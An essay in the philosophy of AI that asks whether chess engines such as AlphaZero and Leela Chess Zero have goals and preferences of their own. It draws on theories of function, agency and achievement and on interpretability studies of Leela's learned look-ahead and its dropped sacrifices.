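Suppose a manager tells two new employees only to increase sales. Anna finds that she sells most by phoning customers early in the morning, while Ben does best by visiting them, and their sales rise equally. The manager's instruction covers both methods, and the manager may have to apologise if the early calls annoy people. But the manager wanted the same thing from both employees, so that wish cannot explain why Anna phones and Ben visits, and the phone calls were not the manager's idea.

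Such an instruction also has unstated limits. If Anna increases sales by lying to customers, the manager can truthfully say that lying was never part of the request. Popa makes a similar allowance in her example of a robot toy that injures a child while running around a flat to entertain them. The robot may have acted in line with its intended goal, but it broke a background norm of safety. A general intention therefore covers only the means that the person would have accepted. It covers the Berlin, since no one at DeepMind had a reason to object to it.

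Accepting an outcome is weaker than preferring it. Two friends who toss a coin to choose between a Thai and an Italian restaurant accept the result in advance. They cannot blame anyone else if the meal is bad, but they do not come to prefer Thai food because the coin landed heads. The engineers' acceptance was weaker than the friends', because the friends knew which choice depended on the toss. When the engineers started a training run, they had no reason to think that its random numbers would determine Black's reply to the Ruy Lopez.

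The comparison with Anna is imperfect because she had tastes of her own before she took the job, and she could resign. AlphaZero had no preferences about openings before training, so one might argue that only the engineers can own the ones it learned.

An athlete coached from childhood is a closer parallel. Suppose a coach teaches twin sisters tennis from the age of six and asks only that they win. One learns to attack at the net and the other to stay at the baseline, and they win equally often. The coach shaped nearly all their habits as players, and neither had a style before the lessons began. But if their styles expressed the coach's preferences, the coach would have to prefer each style to the other.

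The four AlphaZero runs would give the engineers the same contradictory preferences. Saying that the engineers wanted the Berlin from some runs and 3...a6 from others would avoid the contradiction, but it would mean only that they wanted each run to play whatever it turned out to play, which is the general intention again.

The twins can own their styles because they have minds. AlphaZero may lack whatever makes ownership possible, in which case nobody would own its preference for the Berlin. The argument from seeds is a reason to doubt that the engineers own the preference, but it doesn't show that the program does.

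### When the designers asked for variety

The engineers never asked for different openings in the four runs, but another DeepMind team did ask for different ways of playing. In *Diversifying AI*, Tom Zahavy and colleagues trained ten AlphaZero players inside one network, which received a label indicating which player it was supposed to be. Each player learned from a combined reward:

reward = λ × (reward for results) + (1 − λ) × (reward for being different)

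The number λ sets the balance between the two. Player 0 had a λ of 1, so only results counted for it. For the others, the program recorded where each player's pieces stood on average and compared this with the average for the most similar teammate. The reward pushed the two players apart until they reached a set distance, and drew them back together if they went beyond it.

The players developed recognisable habits. Player 5 tended to advance the pawn in front of its king's knight one square and place a bishop behind it, a setup called a fianchetto. Player 3 castled later than its teammates and occasionally castled queenside. Across 3,233 opening positions, the team chose an average of 2.45 different moves per position when each player ran 400 simulations. With 100,000 simulations the figure fell to 1.65, so some of the differences disappeared when the players searched for longer.

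The designers have a strong claim to this variety. They wanted it and wrote a reward for it, and they could have removed the reward by setting λ to 1 for every player. But they did not want player 5 in particular to play the fianchetto. The team would have met their direct request for variety equally well if players 5 and 6 had swapped habits.

Zahavy and colleagues explain that chess is too large for AlphaZero to find perfect play, so it has to settle on one way of playing that they hope is nearly as good. Which way it settles on depends on its memory, computing power and training experience. The engineers chose the memory and computing power, but the training experience also depends on chance.

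The team knew that AlphaZero's opening preferences varied with the seed, and it made use of such differences. It trained three ordinary AlphaZero networks from different seeds, and their combined answers solved more chess puzzles than a single network did. The reply that the designers accepted the random draw therefore fits this team better than the original team. Still, a team can be glad that its networks differ without caring which preferences each one has.

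### Four senses of "belong"

People who disagree about whose preferences these are may mean different things by "belong". A preference can belong to someone because its content came from them, or because they caused it, control it, or deserve credit for it.

| Sense | Question | Aim of winning | Attacks on the king | The Berlin in one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of content | What explains why it is this preference and not another? | The engineers' choice | Mostly the rules of chess | Probably chance in training |
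| Causal origin | Who started the process that produced it? | The engineers | The engineers | The engineers |
| Control | Who can keep, change or remove it? | The engineers | The engineers, by retraining | The engineers, by retraining or choosing another run |
| Credit | Whose skill does it reflect? | The engineers' | Disputed | Probably nobody's |

The engineers caused everything AlphaZero does, including its blunders. But their own teachers also helped cause that behavior, so causing a preference is a poor test of whose preference it is.

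People seem to give human causes extra weight. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants rated a human as more of a cause than an AI system (83 to 57), even when the human had little agency. They also rated the human as more blameworthy (87 to 57), but their counterfactual judgments, about what would have happened otherwise, did not differ between the two. The study asked about blame, and people might judge a harmless preference for certain openings differently.

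Control gives the engineers a better claim, but being able to change a preference does not make it one's own. The engineers can retrain the network, and McGrath and colleagues saved copies of it every 1,000 training steps, so they could also return to an earlier version. A dog's owner may likewise be able to train it not to chase cats, but until the training works, the wish to chase them is the dog's. And if control settled ownership, anyone who obtained a copy of the network and could retrain it would also own its preference for the Berlin.

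### Who gets the credit

Philosophers have discussed credit mainly in connection with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo was trained on human games, so people contributed more to its play than to AlphaZero's.

In *Artificial achievements* (2023), the philosopher Kieval argues that this victory was an achievement directly attributable to the system. Kieval relies on a theory by Gwen Bradford, whose summary in *Featured Philosop-her* (2016) defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that ends in a product. Kieval argues that AI systems can meet these conditions, often through novel and insightful processes that their designers cannot understand.

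Bradford holds that achievements are valuable in themselves because they exercise distinctively human capacities. Kieval notes an awkward consequence of this view, which is that some achievements may have no value if AlphaGo's victory was an achievement but exercised no such capacities.

Karlan, in *Human Achievement and Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that AlphaGo achieved anything. For Karlan, the process matters as well as the result, so reaching the top of Mount Everest by helicopter is not the achievement that climbing it is. Karlan also argues that Go was not difficult for AlphaGo in any obvious sense, since such a program can play millions of games in the time a person needs to play tens or hundreds. AlphaGo's skill takes nothing away from the achievements of human players, just as a fighter jet's speed takes nothing away from a sprinter's.

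Karlan also doubts that AlphaGo was competent in Bradford's sense, which involves having justified true beliefs about what one is doing. He finds it implausible that AlphaGo has the kinds of beliefs and desires needed to act for reasons, though he doesn't rule out that a future system could have them.

Karlan's objection about difficulty relies too heavily on speed. A 100-metre sprint is hard even though it can take only ten seconds. Karlan would do better to argue that AlphaGo makes no effort, which is plausible but harder to establish than its speed.

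The objection about competence depends on Bradford's definition, which explains competence through justified beliefs. Karlan himself prefers to explain it through an agent's capacities and dispositions. AlphaZero has a stable capacity to find strong moves in positions it has never encountered, so it comes closer to competence on Karlan's account than on Bradford's. Karlan could still reply that only an agent can be competent, and that AlphaZero is not one.

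Even if the program deserves no credit, the engineers do not automatically deserve all of it. Building a system that could teach itself three games was difficult, and they did it competently, so by Bradford's standard AlphaZero itself is their achievement. But they did not use any skill at choosing between 3...a6 and the Berlin. The attacking style is less clear, because their methods reliably produced a strong player, but the engineers were not trying to produce an attacking one.

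DeepMind's researchers say they set the goal, but they credit the program with learning how to reach it. In the MIT Technology Review interview, David Silver said that such a system learns for itself "how to achieve the goals we set it" and that AlphaZero's insights were creative because they "weren't given to it by humans". Silver and colleagues likewise wrote that AlphaZero had "independently discovered" the human openings it played in training.

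DeepMind had a reason to stress the program's independence, since it wanted the research to show how much a system could learn without human knowledge. The remarks are therefore weak evidence about who deserves the credit. They are better evidence of what the engineers intended, because people trying to create a particular style of chess would probably not call it the program's discovery.

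## Accounts on which learning makes a goal the system's own

According to the selected-effects theory, a mainstream view in the philosophy of biology, hearts have the function of pumping blood because doing so helped earlier animals survive and reproduce, which is why hearts exist today. On this view, something can get a purpose from its history without anyone assigning it. Some philosophers extend this idea to learning. If they are right, training could have given AlphaZero goals of its own, even though DeepMind's engineers chose the aim of winning.

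### Functions from selection, learning and design

A thing's function is only part of what it does. *Learning and Selection* (2008), a paper on whether learning works like natural selection, notes that hearts also make noises, but that making noise is not their function. A heart too deformed to pump blood still has the function of pumping it, which is why we can say something is wrong with it. Only some histories give a thing a function. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because the waves grind the soft ones down sooner, but a rock's hardness has no function. Rocks don't reproduce, so no rock is hard because hardness helped its ancestors.

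Teleosemantic theories use functions of this kind to explain how a state can be about something. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives an example in which natural selection favoured toads with certain internal states because those toads were better at hunting flies. On such a theory, a toad's state can be about flies even though nobody has ever interpreted it.

Thoughts about protons are harder to explain this way, since thinking about protons didn't help our ancestors survive. The philosopher Ruth Millikan answers that natural selection gave functions to the mechanisms that form beliefs, and that each new belief derives its function from the mechanism that produced it. David Papineau holds that learning is itself a selection process and gives beliefs their functions directly. The function of an artefact such as a can-opener usually has a simpler explanation, which is that someone designed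 it to open cans.

The disagreement between Millikan and Papineau matters for AlphaZero, though neither was writing about it. DeepMind's engineers designed AlphaZero's training procedure to produce strong players. If a learned state gets its function from the mechanism that produced it, the functions of AlphaZero's preferences come from the engineers through the training procedure, but if learning confers functions directly, they need not come from anyone.

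Papineau's position requires learning to be a kind of selection. *Learning and Selection* defines selection as requiring repeated copying, variation among the copies, and surroundings that cause some variants to be copied more than others. The learning of a pigeon that gets food by pecking a button nearly fits this definition, because the pigeon tries various things and only the pecks become more frequent. But the paper concludes that people acquire many of their beliefs by processes that do not fit it.

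AlphaZero's training only partly fits the definition. The program tries different moves, and those that lead to better positions become more common, as the pecks do. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* treats the training of neural networks as artificial selection, but points out that mutations are random whereas training moves the parameters towards a lower loss. The definition requires variation but not randomness, so this difference is not decisive. A greater obstacle is that each version of AlphaZero's network has a single successor, so game results can't select among rival networks.

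Nicholas Shea avoids this obstacle by accepting several sources of function. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) lists three: natural selection, a contribution to the survival of a single organism or system, and learning from feedback. An outcome counts as a success if earlier outcomes of the same kind helped to create or reinforce the behaviour that now produces it. Shea includes learning because, like selection, it builds complex systems that can reliably bring about a result in varied conditions. Learning can do this without being a form of selection, and AlphaZero's training built such a system.

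### Dretske's bird

Functions alone do not make something an agent, or the heart would be one. Fred Dretske, who wrote about agency from the 1980s on, defined action as behaviour governed by thought, and argued that only learning can put thought in charge. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out three conditions that a piece of behaviour, B, must meet to be an action:

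1. An internal state, R, goes together with some feature, E, of the surroundings.
2. The system learns to produce B when it is in state R.
3. It learns this partly because R goes together with E.

A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets all three. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. While exploring, the bird pecks at some pellets, finds them good to eat, and gradually learns to pick them out. The visual state now causes the pecking because it occurred with red pellets in the past. According to Dretske, the state has come to represent red pellets, and the bird in some sense believes they are there.

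The third condition excludes a bird in which the same visual state had triggered pecking since birth. The state would still cause the pecking, but the bird's past encounters with red pellets would not help explain why it does.

According to Butlin, Dretske argued in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because intelligence has to be a product of learning and nothing artificial can be. Yet Dretske's own 1988 book had mentioned learning in neural networks. AlphaZero shows how the conclusion fails, because a system that people built can still learn its connections. People built the network and the search, but the link between an active rook and a high value estimate came from games.

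*Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), a reply from the same year, doubts that learning has to come before the internal state. It distinguishes between a system gaining a new internal state and an existing state coming to represent something. Engineers could then give a machine states that are "destined" to represent particular things once it starts work. For instance, they could install a pattern that responds to open files, and it would come to represent open files through the machine's later games.

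### An image classifier and an Atari player

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. His counterexample is AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. In training, AlexNet assigns each category a probability for a given image, and the training procedure compares these probabilities with the correct label and adjusts the network. Some internal pattern comes to correlate with pictures of pandas, and training connects it to the answer "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

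He contrasts it with DQN, DeepMind's 2015 program for Atari video games. DQN receives the pixels on the screen and any change in the score. Nobody tells it the right action, and each action affects what appears on the screen next. It must therefore learn to give up points now for more points later. It does this with an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in situation s. After each action it moves the estimate in the direction of the error

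R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward it has just received, Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a discount on later reward.

In an invented game, the player can take a coin worth one point, which ends the round, or pick up a key worth nothing, which opens a chest worth ten. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 1, and each update corrects half of the error. The first time DQN opens the chest, the error is 10, so its estimate for opening the chest rises to 5. The next time it picks up the key, the error is 0 + 5 − 0 = 5, so its estimate for the key rises to 2.5. The coin's estimate can never pass 1, so DQN already favours the key, although picking up the key earns no points.

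Butlin builds his account on this ability. On his account, an agent produces some of its outputs selectively, through a process that includes learning. That process must also be sensitive to instrumental value, which means that it uses information about how outputs change later inputs and works to increase a particular kind of feedback over a whole episode, such as a game. All and only agents in this sense have goals. DQN has them because it picks up keys for what they lead to. AlexNet's labels have no effect on which picture comes next, so it has no goals on this account.

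Two other kinds of program fall outside the account. A planner uses a model of its surroundings, supplied by a programmer, to look for the best course of action. It chooses actions for the sake of a later result, but it has learned nothing. A program for a "multi-armed bandit" problem learns which of several levers pays best, but pulling a lever doesn't change the levers, so the program has no effects on them to exploit.

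The argument against Dretske depends on the judgement that AlexNet is not an agent. Someone who does not share it could keep Dretske's conditions and count image classifiers as very simple agents. AlexNet and DQN would still differ, because only DQN learns means to a later result.

### Applying the account to AlphaZero

Butlin does not discuss AlphaZero, so what follows is an application of his account to a harder case than his own.

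The case against AlphaZero's goal being its own starts with its search, which plans ahead using rules that DeepMind's engineers supplied. AlphaZero could do this before it had learned anything. Its training looks more like AlexNet's. For each position, the network learns to match two targets, the game's result and the share of search visits each move received. The updates include no information about which position followed which.

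The value estimate also does not aim at good results, since the loss is just as small when the network correctly predicts a defeat as when it correctly predicts a win. It can seem, then, that AlphaZero promotes winning only through a part that does not learn.

What separates AlphaZero from AlexNet is the origin of the answers. People labelled AlexNet's pictures, whereas AlphaZero's own moves produced both the positions and the results. The result attached to a position on move 10 may depend on what happened on move 60, so it carries information about distant consequences. Suppose a position occurs in ten training games, and the side to move wins five, draws three and loses two. The value part of the loss is

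5(1 − v)² + 3v² + 2(−1 − v)²

and it is smallest when v is 0.3, the average result. The value estimate thus learns what tends to follow from a position when AlphaZero plays it.

Monte Carlo control, a simple method that Butlin accepts as sufficient for agency, learns in a similar way to AlphaZero. The program plays many complete episodes, averages the reward that followed each action, switches to the actions with higher averages, and repeats. It never represents which situation an action leads to, and that information affects its learning only through the reward totals. AlphaZero evaluates positions rather than actions and needs the rules to connect the two, but it also alternates between estimating values from results and changing its choices to match. Monte Carlo control keeps these two steps separate as well, so their separation cannot disqualify AlphaZero from agency.

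DQN's scores on Atari games rise as it learns, but AlphaZero's total reward in self-play does not. One network plays both sides, so every +1 for White is a −1 for Black, and the total is zero in every game. If a learning process has to increase reward over an episode, AlphaZero's seems to fail that requirement. But training does improve each side's choices against the other's, just as two sisters who practise only against each other can both become strong players although their combined score never changes. The improvement shows when the network plays an older version of itself, as it did when McGrath and colleagues matched successive versions.

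AlphaZero therefore qualifies, and it does so through self-play rather than search.

| System | Does it learn? | Do its outputs affect later inputs in training? | Does the process promote reward over an episode? | Does it have goals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Yes | No | No | No |
| Planner with a supplied model | No | It has no training | Yes | No |
| DQN | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monte Carlo control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
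| AlphaZero | Yes | Yes, in self-play | Yes, for the side to move | Yes, on this analysis |

AlphaZero may also qualify in another way. Butlin imagines a chatbot built on a language model, which has learned from text how people tend to reply. He allows that the chatbot could act instrumentally if it could also evaluate future states of the conversation and choose its words accordingly. AlphaZero, by contrast, learned its evaluations and was given its predictions. But if any mixture of learning and look-ahead were enough, today's Stockfish would have goals too, since it guides its search with a trained network. Self-play is a stronger reason to count AlphaZero, because in self-play the program's learning depends on the consequences of its moves.

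### Winning, activity and the Berlin

Butlin distinguishes the functions of a system's features from the goals of the whole system. A feature's function is to produce the effect that caused training to keep it, while the system's goal is to get more of the feedback that its learning promotes. On his account, AlphaZero's goal is a better result, and its liking for active pieces is a feature whose function is to help bring that about. When AlphaZero puts both rooks on the sixth row, it acts for the sake of winning and has no further goal of having active rooks.

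So on this account, the one goal AlphaZero acquires has the same content as the one the engineers chose, but that does not make it theirs alone. Parents may want their daughter to become a doctor, and she may come to want it herself. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) distinguishes autonomy in means, where a system finds its own way to a specified goal, from autonomy in ends, where it generates its own goals. In chess, AlphaZero has a great deal of autonomy in means but none in ends.

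AlphaZero's preference for the Berlin defence is not a goal either, and whether it has a function depends on what keeps it in place. Philosophers of biology discuss a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who comes to repair it, though poisoning people isn't the leak's function. A preference between two equally good replies could persist in a similar way, without improving AlphaZero's results, if the loop between move prior and visit shares is all that maintains it. If practice has instead made the network slightly better at Berlin positions, the preference persists partly because it wins points, and it has the function of winning them.

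A learning history also leaves open how to describe the goal. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) recalls Jerry Fodor's complaint that functions may not settle what a state represents. A toad's state might be about flies or about small dark moving things, since the two occurred together in the toads' past. In AlphaZero's training, winning and an outcome signal of +1 always occurred together. If the engineers began to award +1 for draws and continued training, the network would presumably learn to draw. Training therefore seems to direct AlphaZero toward the signal, which indicates winning because of the engineers' scoring rule.

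### Frozen, copied and duplicated networks

On Butlin's view, a system becomes an agent gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what it does, and it remains one after training ends because that learning still explains its outputs. So AlphaZero can still be an agent during a match, when its parameters are fixed and it can no longer learn. Butlin prefers this to the view that only a system able to learn is an agent, which would make the untrained AlphaZero an agent but not the version that beat Stockfish. He seems right, because a person who loses the ability to form new memories can still play chess to win.

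Other accounts give more weight to adaptation. According to *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, agency comes in degrees and depends partly on how well a system adjusts when the effects of its actions change. An AlphaZero that was no longer being trained would rate modestly on this criterion. If someone banned castling and updated the rules in its search, it would stop considering the move, but its value estimates would still reflect games in which kings could castle.

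In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained a network on positions from ten million human games to predict how the chess program Stockfish 16 evaluated the available moves. The network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess without looking ahead. Its moves advance later goals as well as a grandmaster's do. But during training, its moves never affected which position came next, and each example gave the right answer.

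Butlin denies that such copies are agents. The original engine rates a move highly because the move is useful, but the copy learns without regard to whether the move is useful. Talking about the copy's reasons would "merely be an interpretative gloss" on its training data. By this standard, AlphaZero has the goal of winning and Ruoss and colleagues' network does not, although both appear to any opponent to be playing to win.

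A sharper version of the case makes the two networks identical. Suppose DeepMind had saved every batch of AlphaZero's training data in order, and had started a second network from the same random parameters. If this network trained on the saved batches with the same arithmetic, every update would be the same, so it would finish with the same parameters. But it would only have received the games, which the original produced through its own play. Butlin's reasoning about copies seems to imply that the original has a goal and the second network has none, even though no test of the two networks could reveal this difference.

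History sometimes matters in this way. A perfect forgery of a Vermeer is not a Vermeer, even if no laboratory test could distinguish the two, because someone else painted it. But it still depicts the same thing as the original. Similarly, the histories of the two networks explain where a preference originated, but it is less obvious that they determine whether a network has the preference at all.

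The philosopher Donald Davidson described the extreme case in 1987. Swampman is a creature that forms by a freak accident and matches a living human being molecule for molecule, but has no ancestors and has learned nothing. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) presents him as a challenge to theories that base representation on evolution alone, and treats Shea's inclusion of other histories as a useful response. That response helps with trained networks, which have a history of learning, but not with Swampman in his first moments, when he has no history.

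AlphaZero's equivalent of Swampman would be a network whose random starting parameters happened to match the trained ones. It would make the same sacrifices and beat the same opponents. Butlin accepts that Swampman would not immediately be an agent, and he would presumably say the same of this network. Suppose it then played games, and training left its parameters unchanged because they predicted the results well. Feedback would have begun to preserve the parameters, and Butlin counts preservation by feedback as part of what gives rise to functions and goals. The network could therefore become an agent and acquire a goal without changing at all, which is odd.

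Accounts based on present abilities avoid this oddity. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines agency by the ability to model what would happen if one acted differently. AlphaZero's tree search does something like this whenever it examines moves it will not play. By this definition, the accidental duplicate could count as an agent from the start, as long as it had the search. So could the Stockfish of 2017, with its hand-written values. Learning might then explain what an engine prefers, but not why it is an agent.

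Butlin objects that theories of this kind struggle to distinguish AlexNet from DQN, since neither reasons much about any single output. This is a good reason to look at DQN's history. The objection has less force for AlphaZero, which examines hundreds of continuations before each move.

### Why learning should matter more than design

Daniel Dennett asked Dretske why the connection between surroundings, internal state and behaviour has to come from learning, when evolution or design could produce the same one. Butlin mentions the simple answer that without the learning requirement, thermostats would be agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. He finds this answer unsatisfying. It shows which cases the requirement excludes, but not why learning should make the difference. He adds that agents may need some independence from their designers'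 knowledge, then grants Dretske the requirement so that he can discuss other matters.

Suppose two chess engines both give a higher value to a position with a rook on an open file. One does so because a programmer who believed that rooks belong there typed in a weight. The other learned to do so because rooks on open files went together with wins in its own games. The programmer's weight would be the same even if the belief were false, whereas the learned value depends on how the games went. If the rules had made open files useless, the learned value would have been different without anyone having to notice that they were useless. Tomašev and colleagues observed this kind of change when they retrained AlphaZero under altered rules.

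This explains why learning matters more than design, but not why it should matter more than evolution. An inherited instinct also depends on what worked in the past, not on anyone's opinion. For example, a spider that has never seen a web can build one that catches flies. Butlin writes at one point that goals need a particular kind of history of learning or selection, which allows for instincts, but his formal definition requires learning.

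A defender of the derived-goal view can still object that people designed the learning. DeepMind's engineers decided that AlphaZero would learn and chose the procedure and the reward signal, so whatever it learned was the output of their invention. But the bird did not choose how it would learn or that pellets would taste good either. Both were products of evolution, and the bird learned where the food was. If a reward that comes from outside prevents a learner from having its own goals, the bird has none. The objector has to add that a reward chosen by a mind is different from one that evolved, which brings the argument back to Dennett's survival robot.

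Butlin points out that every real way of learning arose through natural selection or design and so has a function itself. He thinks this should make people more confident that what it produces answers to real standards. On Millikan's theory, the same fact makes it harder to say that the goals are AlphaZero's alone. Products derive their functions from the mechanism that makes them, and people designed this mechanism, so AlphaZero may have the goal of winning and still get it from them. Not every preference would be so easy to trace back to the designers. The engineers built the training procedure to find moves that win, so a liking for active pieces is the sort of thing it was meant to produce, but a preference for the Berlin over an equally good reply is not.

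*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that teleosemantics assumes a system that already uses its internal states in an organised way, and explains only what those states are about. AlphaZero's engineers built that organisation. Before the first training game, they had written the search to favour moves with high value estimates, and training then determined which positions received them. Learning can therefore explain why AlphaZero judges an exposed king to be worth several pawns, but not why it seeks the positions it judges to be good.

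## Learned preferences that work against winning

Active pieces and attacks on the king usually help AlphaZero win, so a defender of the derived-goal view can say that these preferences serve the designers' aim. AlphaZero's preference for the Berlin defence is harder to explain this way, but it doesn't reduce the program's chances of winning. A preference that made a program lose would be a better test, because the designers would not have asked for it and would want to remove it. It would therefore be more plausible to call that preference the program's own.

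The clearest candidate comes from Leela Chess Zero, the open-source engine built on AlphaZero's method. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found thousands of positions in which the network ranks a winning move first partway through its calculation but ends up ranking a worse move above it. Most of the dropped moves begin a sacrifice, and most of the replacements are quiet moves.

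### Look-ahead without a search

Leela normally combines its network with a tree search, but researchers can switch the search off. The network then passes the position through its fifteen layers once and gives each legal move a probability, and Leela plays the move with the highest one. This procedure doesn't try out moves on a board, so one might expect the network to rely only on how the position looks now.

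Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that Leela's network also uses information about future moves. The network keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each of the 64 squares. The researchers took puzzles with one winning move and altered each position slightly, for example by adding or removing a piece, so that Leela's choice changed. They then ran the original puzzle but replaced the numbers for one square with those from the altered position. If this made the winning move less probable, that square had held information the network needed.

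The square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply, mattered far more than most. Replacing the network's numbers for that square in layer 10 had an average effect equivalent to cutting the winning move's probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from this square back to the square of the first move. A simple probe could identify the player's second move with 92 per cent accuracy.

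*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the player's third and fourth moves. The probe was much less accurate for the fourth, though still better than on an untrained network. The network also seems to consider alternatives, since disrupting the squares of one line often led it to choose another. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the type of position.

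The network may work through moves one at a time, as a person might, or it may have learned to recognise patterns that span several moves. These experiments do not show which. Either way, information about a winning continuation can be present before the network produces its answer.

### Solutions that disappear

Sandmann and colleagues adapted the logit lens to find out what the network would play at each layer. They set the contributions of all later layers to zero, then passed the result to the part of the network that produces the move prior, which gave a full set of move probabilities for each layer. In a tournament between these versions, ratings rose from 351 for the input alone to 1,670 for the second-to-last layer and 2,268 for the complete network, so the moves read from intermediate layers reflect some real chess ability.

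The researchers started with about 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess and kept those whose first move a weaker network rated as unlikely. In 8,648 of these, which they call forgotten puzzles, the full network ranked the correct first move highest at some earlier layer but not in its final output. They also required the full network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50 per cent once the correct earlier moves had been played. The network solved another 23,601 puzzles that passed the same difficulty filter.

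The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, and the network plays a quiet move instead in 68.3 per cent. Difficult puzzles often involve sacrifices anyway, so a separate set of 10,000 puzzles gives a fairer comparison. In that set, 57 per cent of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26 per cent of the solved ones.

In one forgotten puzzle, White's rook stands between the two queens. The rook can capture on g7 with check, which opens the line between them. When Black takes the rook, White's queen captures Black's. The table gives the probability of the rook capture and two other moves at several layers. Layer numbers start at 0, so layer 13 is the second to last.

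| White's move | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook takes g7, check | 35.0% | 54.5% | 82.7% | 80.7% | 50.8% | 31.6% |
| Queen takes a7 | 52.4% | 31.2% | 14.9% | 8.1% | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| King to f1 | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 6.2% | 30.4% | 53.0% |

The network plays the king move. Stockfish evaluates White as about six pawns ahead after the rook capture and about two and a half pawns behind after the king move.

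The rook capture already ranked first at layer 0, where the moves read out are very weak chess. Its early lead may therefore reflect a general tendency to favour captures and checks rather than calculation. To find out whether look-ahead supports the dropped solutions, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on forgotten puzzles. They took 2,068 cases in which look-ahead seemed to be present and the correct move still ranked first at layer 13. Cutting the single link from the square of the player's second move to that of the first displaced the correct move from first place in 29.9 per cent of these cases, compared with 9.8 per cent when they cut all 4,095 other links in the same component.

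Look-ahead thus contributes to a large minority of these solutions, and perhaps more, because the information can also take other routes. In the remaining cases, the intermediate layers may have favoured the right move for a poor reason.

### What the value estimate adds

In 97.0 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the network's value estimate is better after the correct move than after the move it chose. In the puzzle above, the network gives White a 99.5 per cent chance of winning after the rook capture and 0.9 per cent after the king move.

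However, the researchers obtained these figures by making each move on the board and running the network again. When the network chooses a move without search, its only input is the original position. For these positions it estimates, on average, a 21.6 per cent chance of winning, 42.1 per cent of drawing and 36.3 per cent of losing. In the example, it estimates White's chance of winning at 20 per cent.

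These low estimates are consistent with the moves the network would play. On average, it gives the solution a prior of 16.9 per cent and estimates a 75.7 per cent chance of winning after that move. The solution therefore contributes about 0.169 × 75.7, or 12.8 percentage points, to the expected chance of winning. Adding the contributions of all other moves gives 23.0 per cent, close to the direct estimate of 21.6. The network thus underrates both the solution and the position in which it is available, but its evaluation is usually right once the solution has been played.

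### A late shift towards safe play

To explain why the solutions disappear, Sandmann and colleagues measured what kinds of move each layer favours. They borrowed concepts such as king safety and threats from the hand-written evaluation function of Stockfish 8. For each concept c they calculated

Δc = Σ π(m) · [c(after m) − c(before m)]

where π(m) is the probability a layer gives to move m, and the sum covers all legal moves. Suppose an attacking move lowers the safety of one's own king by 0.5 and a quiet move raises it by 0.5. A layer that gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has a score of −0.3. If a later layer gives them 0.3 and 0.7, the score rises to +0.2.

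Across 10,000 positions from games between computers, the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. They put less weight on moves that make threats or expose the opponent's king.

To try to reverse this shift, the researchers calculated a direction in the network's internal numbers that weakens its preference for reducing the opponent's threats, and added it at layer 13. The network then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles that had not been used to choose this setting. Random changes to the network helped much less.

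Concepts that closely track captures, checks and sacrifices, which puzzles often reward, tended to work better. The safety concepts might therefore simply stand in for such moves, but the concept for the opponent's threats worked better than this relation predicts. Steering uncovers solutions the network had suppressed, but it also pushes the network towards sharp moves that it had not found before. In the set of 10,000 puzzles, steering solved 519 more and lost 129. It solved 62.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles and 34.4 per cent of those that no layer had solved, which implies that nearly half of the 519 were new to every layer.

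Training might have taught the network to play these quiet moves. To check, Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's self-play search on every forgotten puzzle, using the settings from the network's training. On average, 93.1 per cent of the search's visits went to the correct move, which was the most visited in 99.4 per cent of puzzles. Since the move prior learns to match these visit shares, training on these positions would have pushed it towards the solution. The researchers think the positions most likely never came up in training.

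This evidence has gaps. Other Leela networks also forget solutions, but the steering experiments used only one network. Stockfish's concepts approximate whatever the network represents, and the researchers applied them only to the position immediately after a move. They have not identified how the network implements its caution.

### A preference, a habit or a malfunction

The designers' general intention to win covers a preference for the Berlin Defence, but not a king move that throws away a won game. If Leela's caution in these positions is a preference, it is hard to see how it could be the designers'.

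The caution can arguably be called the network's own preference because it fits the definition of a playing preference. It consistently pushes in one direction across thousands of positions, and researchers can change the network's moves by weakening it.

The network, though, seems to favour moves that look safe at first glance, whether or not they lead to safety. A desire for safety should lead to moves that the network evaluates as safe, but in the example it estimates that White has a 91 per cent chance of losing after the king move. In 45.6 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the solution ends in checkmate, after which the opponent can threaten nothing.

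This looks more like a habit that works in ordinary positions and fails in rare ones. Giving up a queen usually loses, so a quick guess should normally reject it. The complete network is also about 600 rating points stronger than the version that stops at layer 13, even though the final layer drops many correct sacrifices. Similarly, a driver who brakes at any sign of trouble may skid on ice. The habit is the driver's own, but it isn't evidence that the driver wants to skid.

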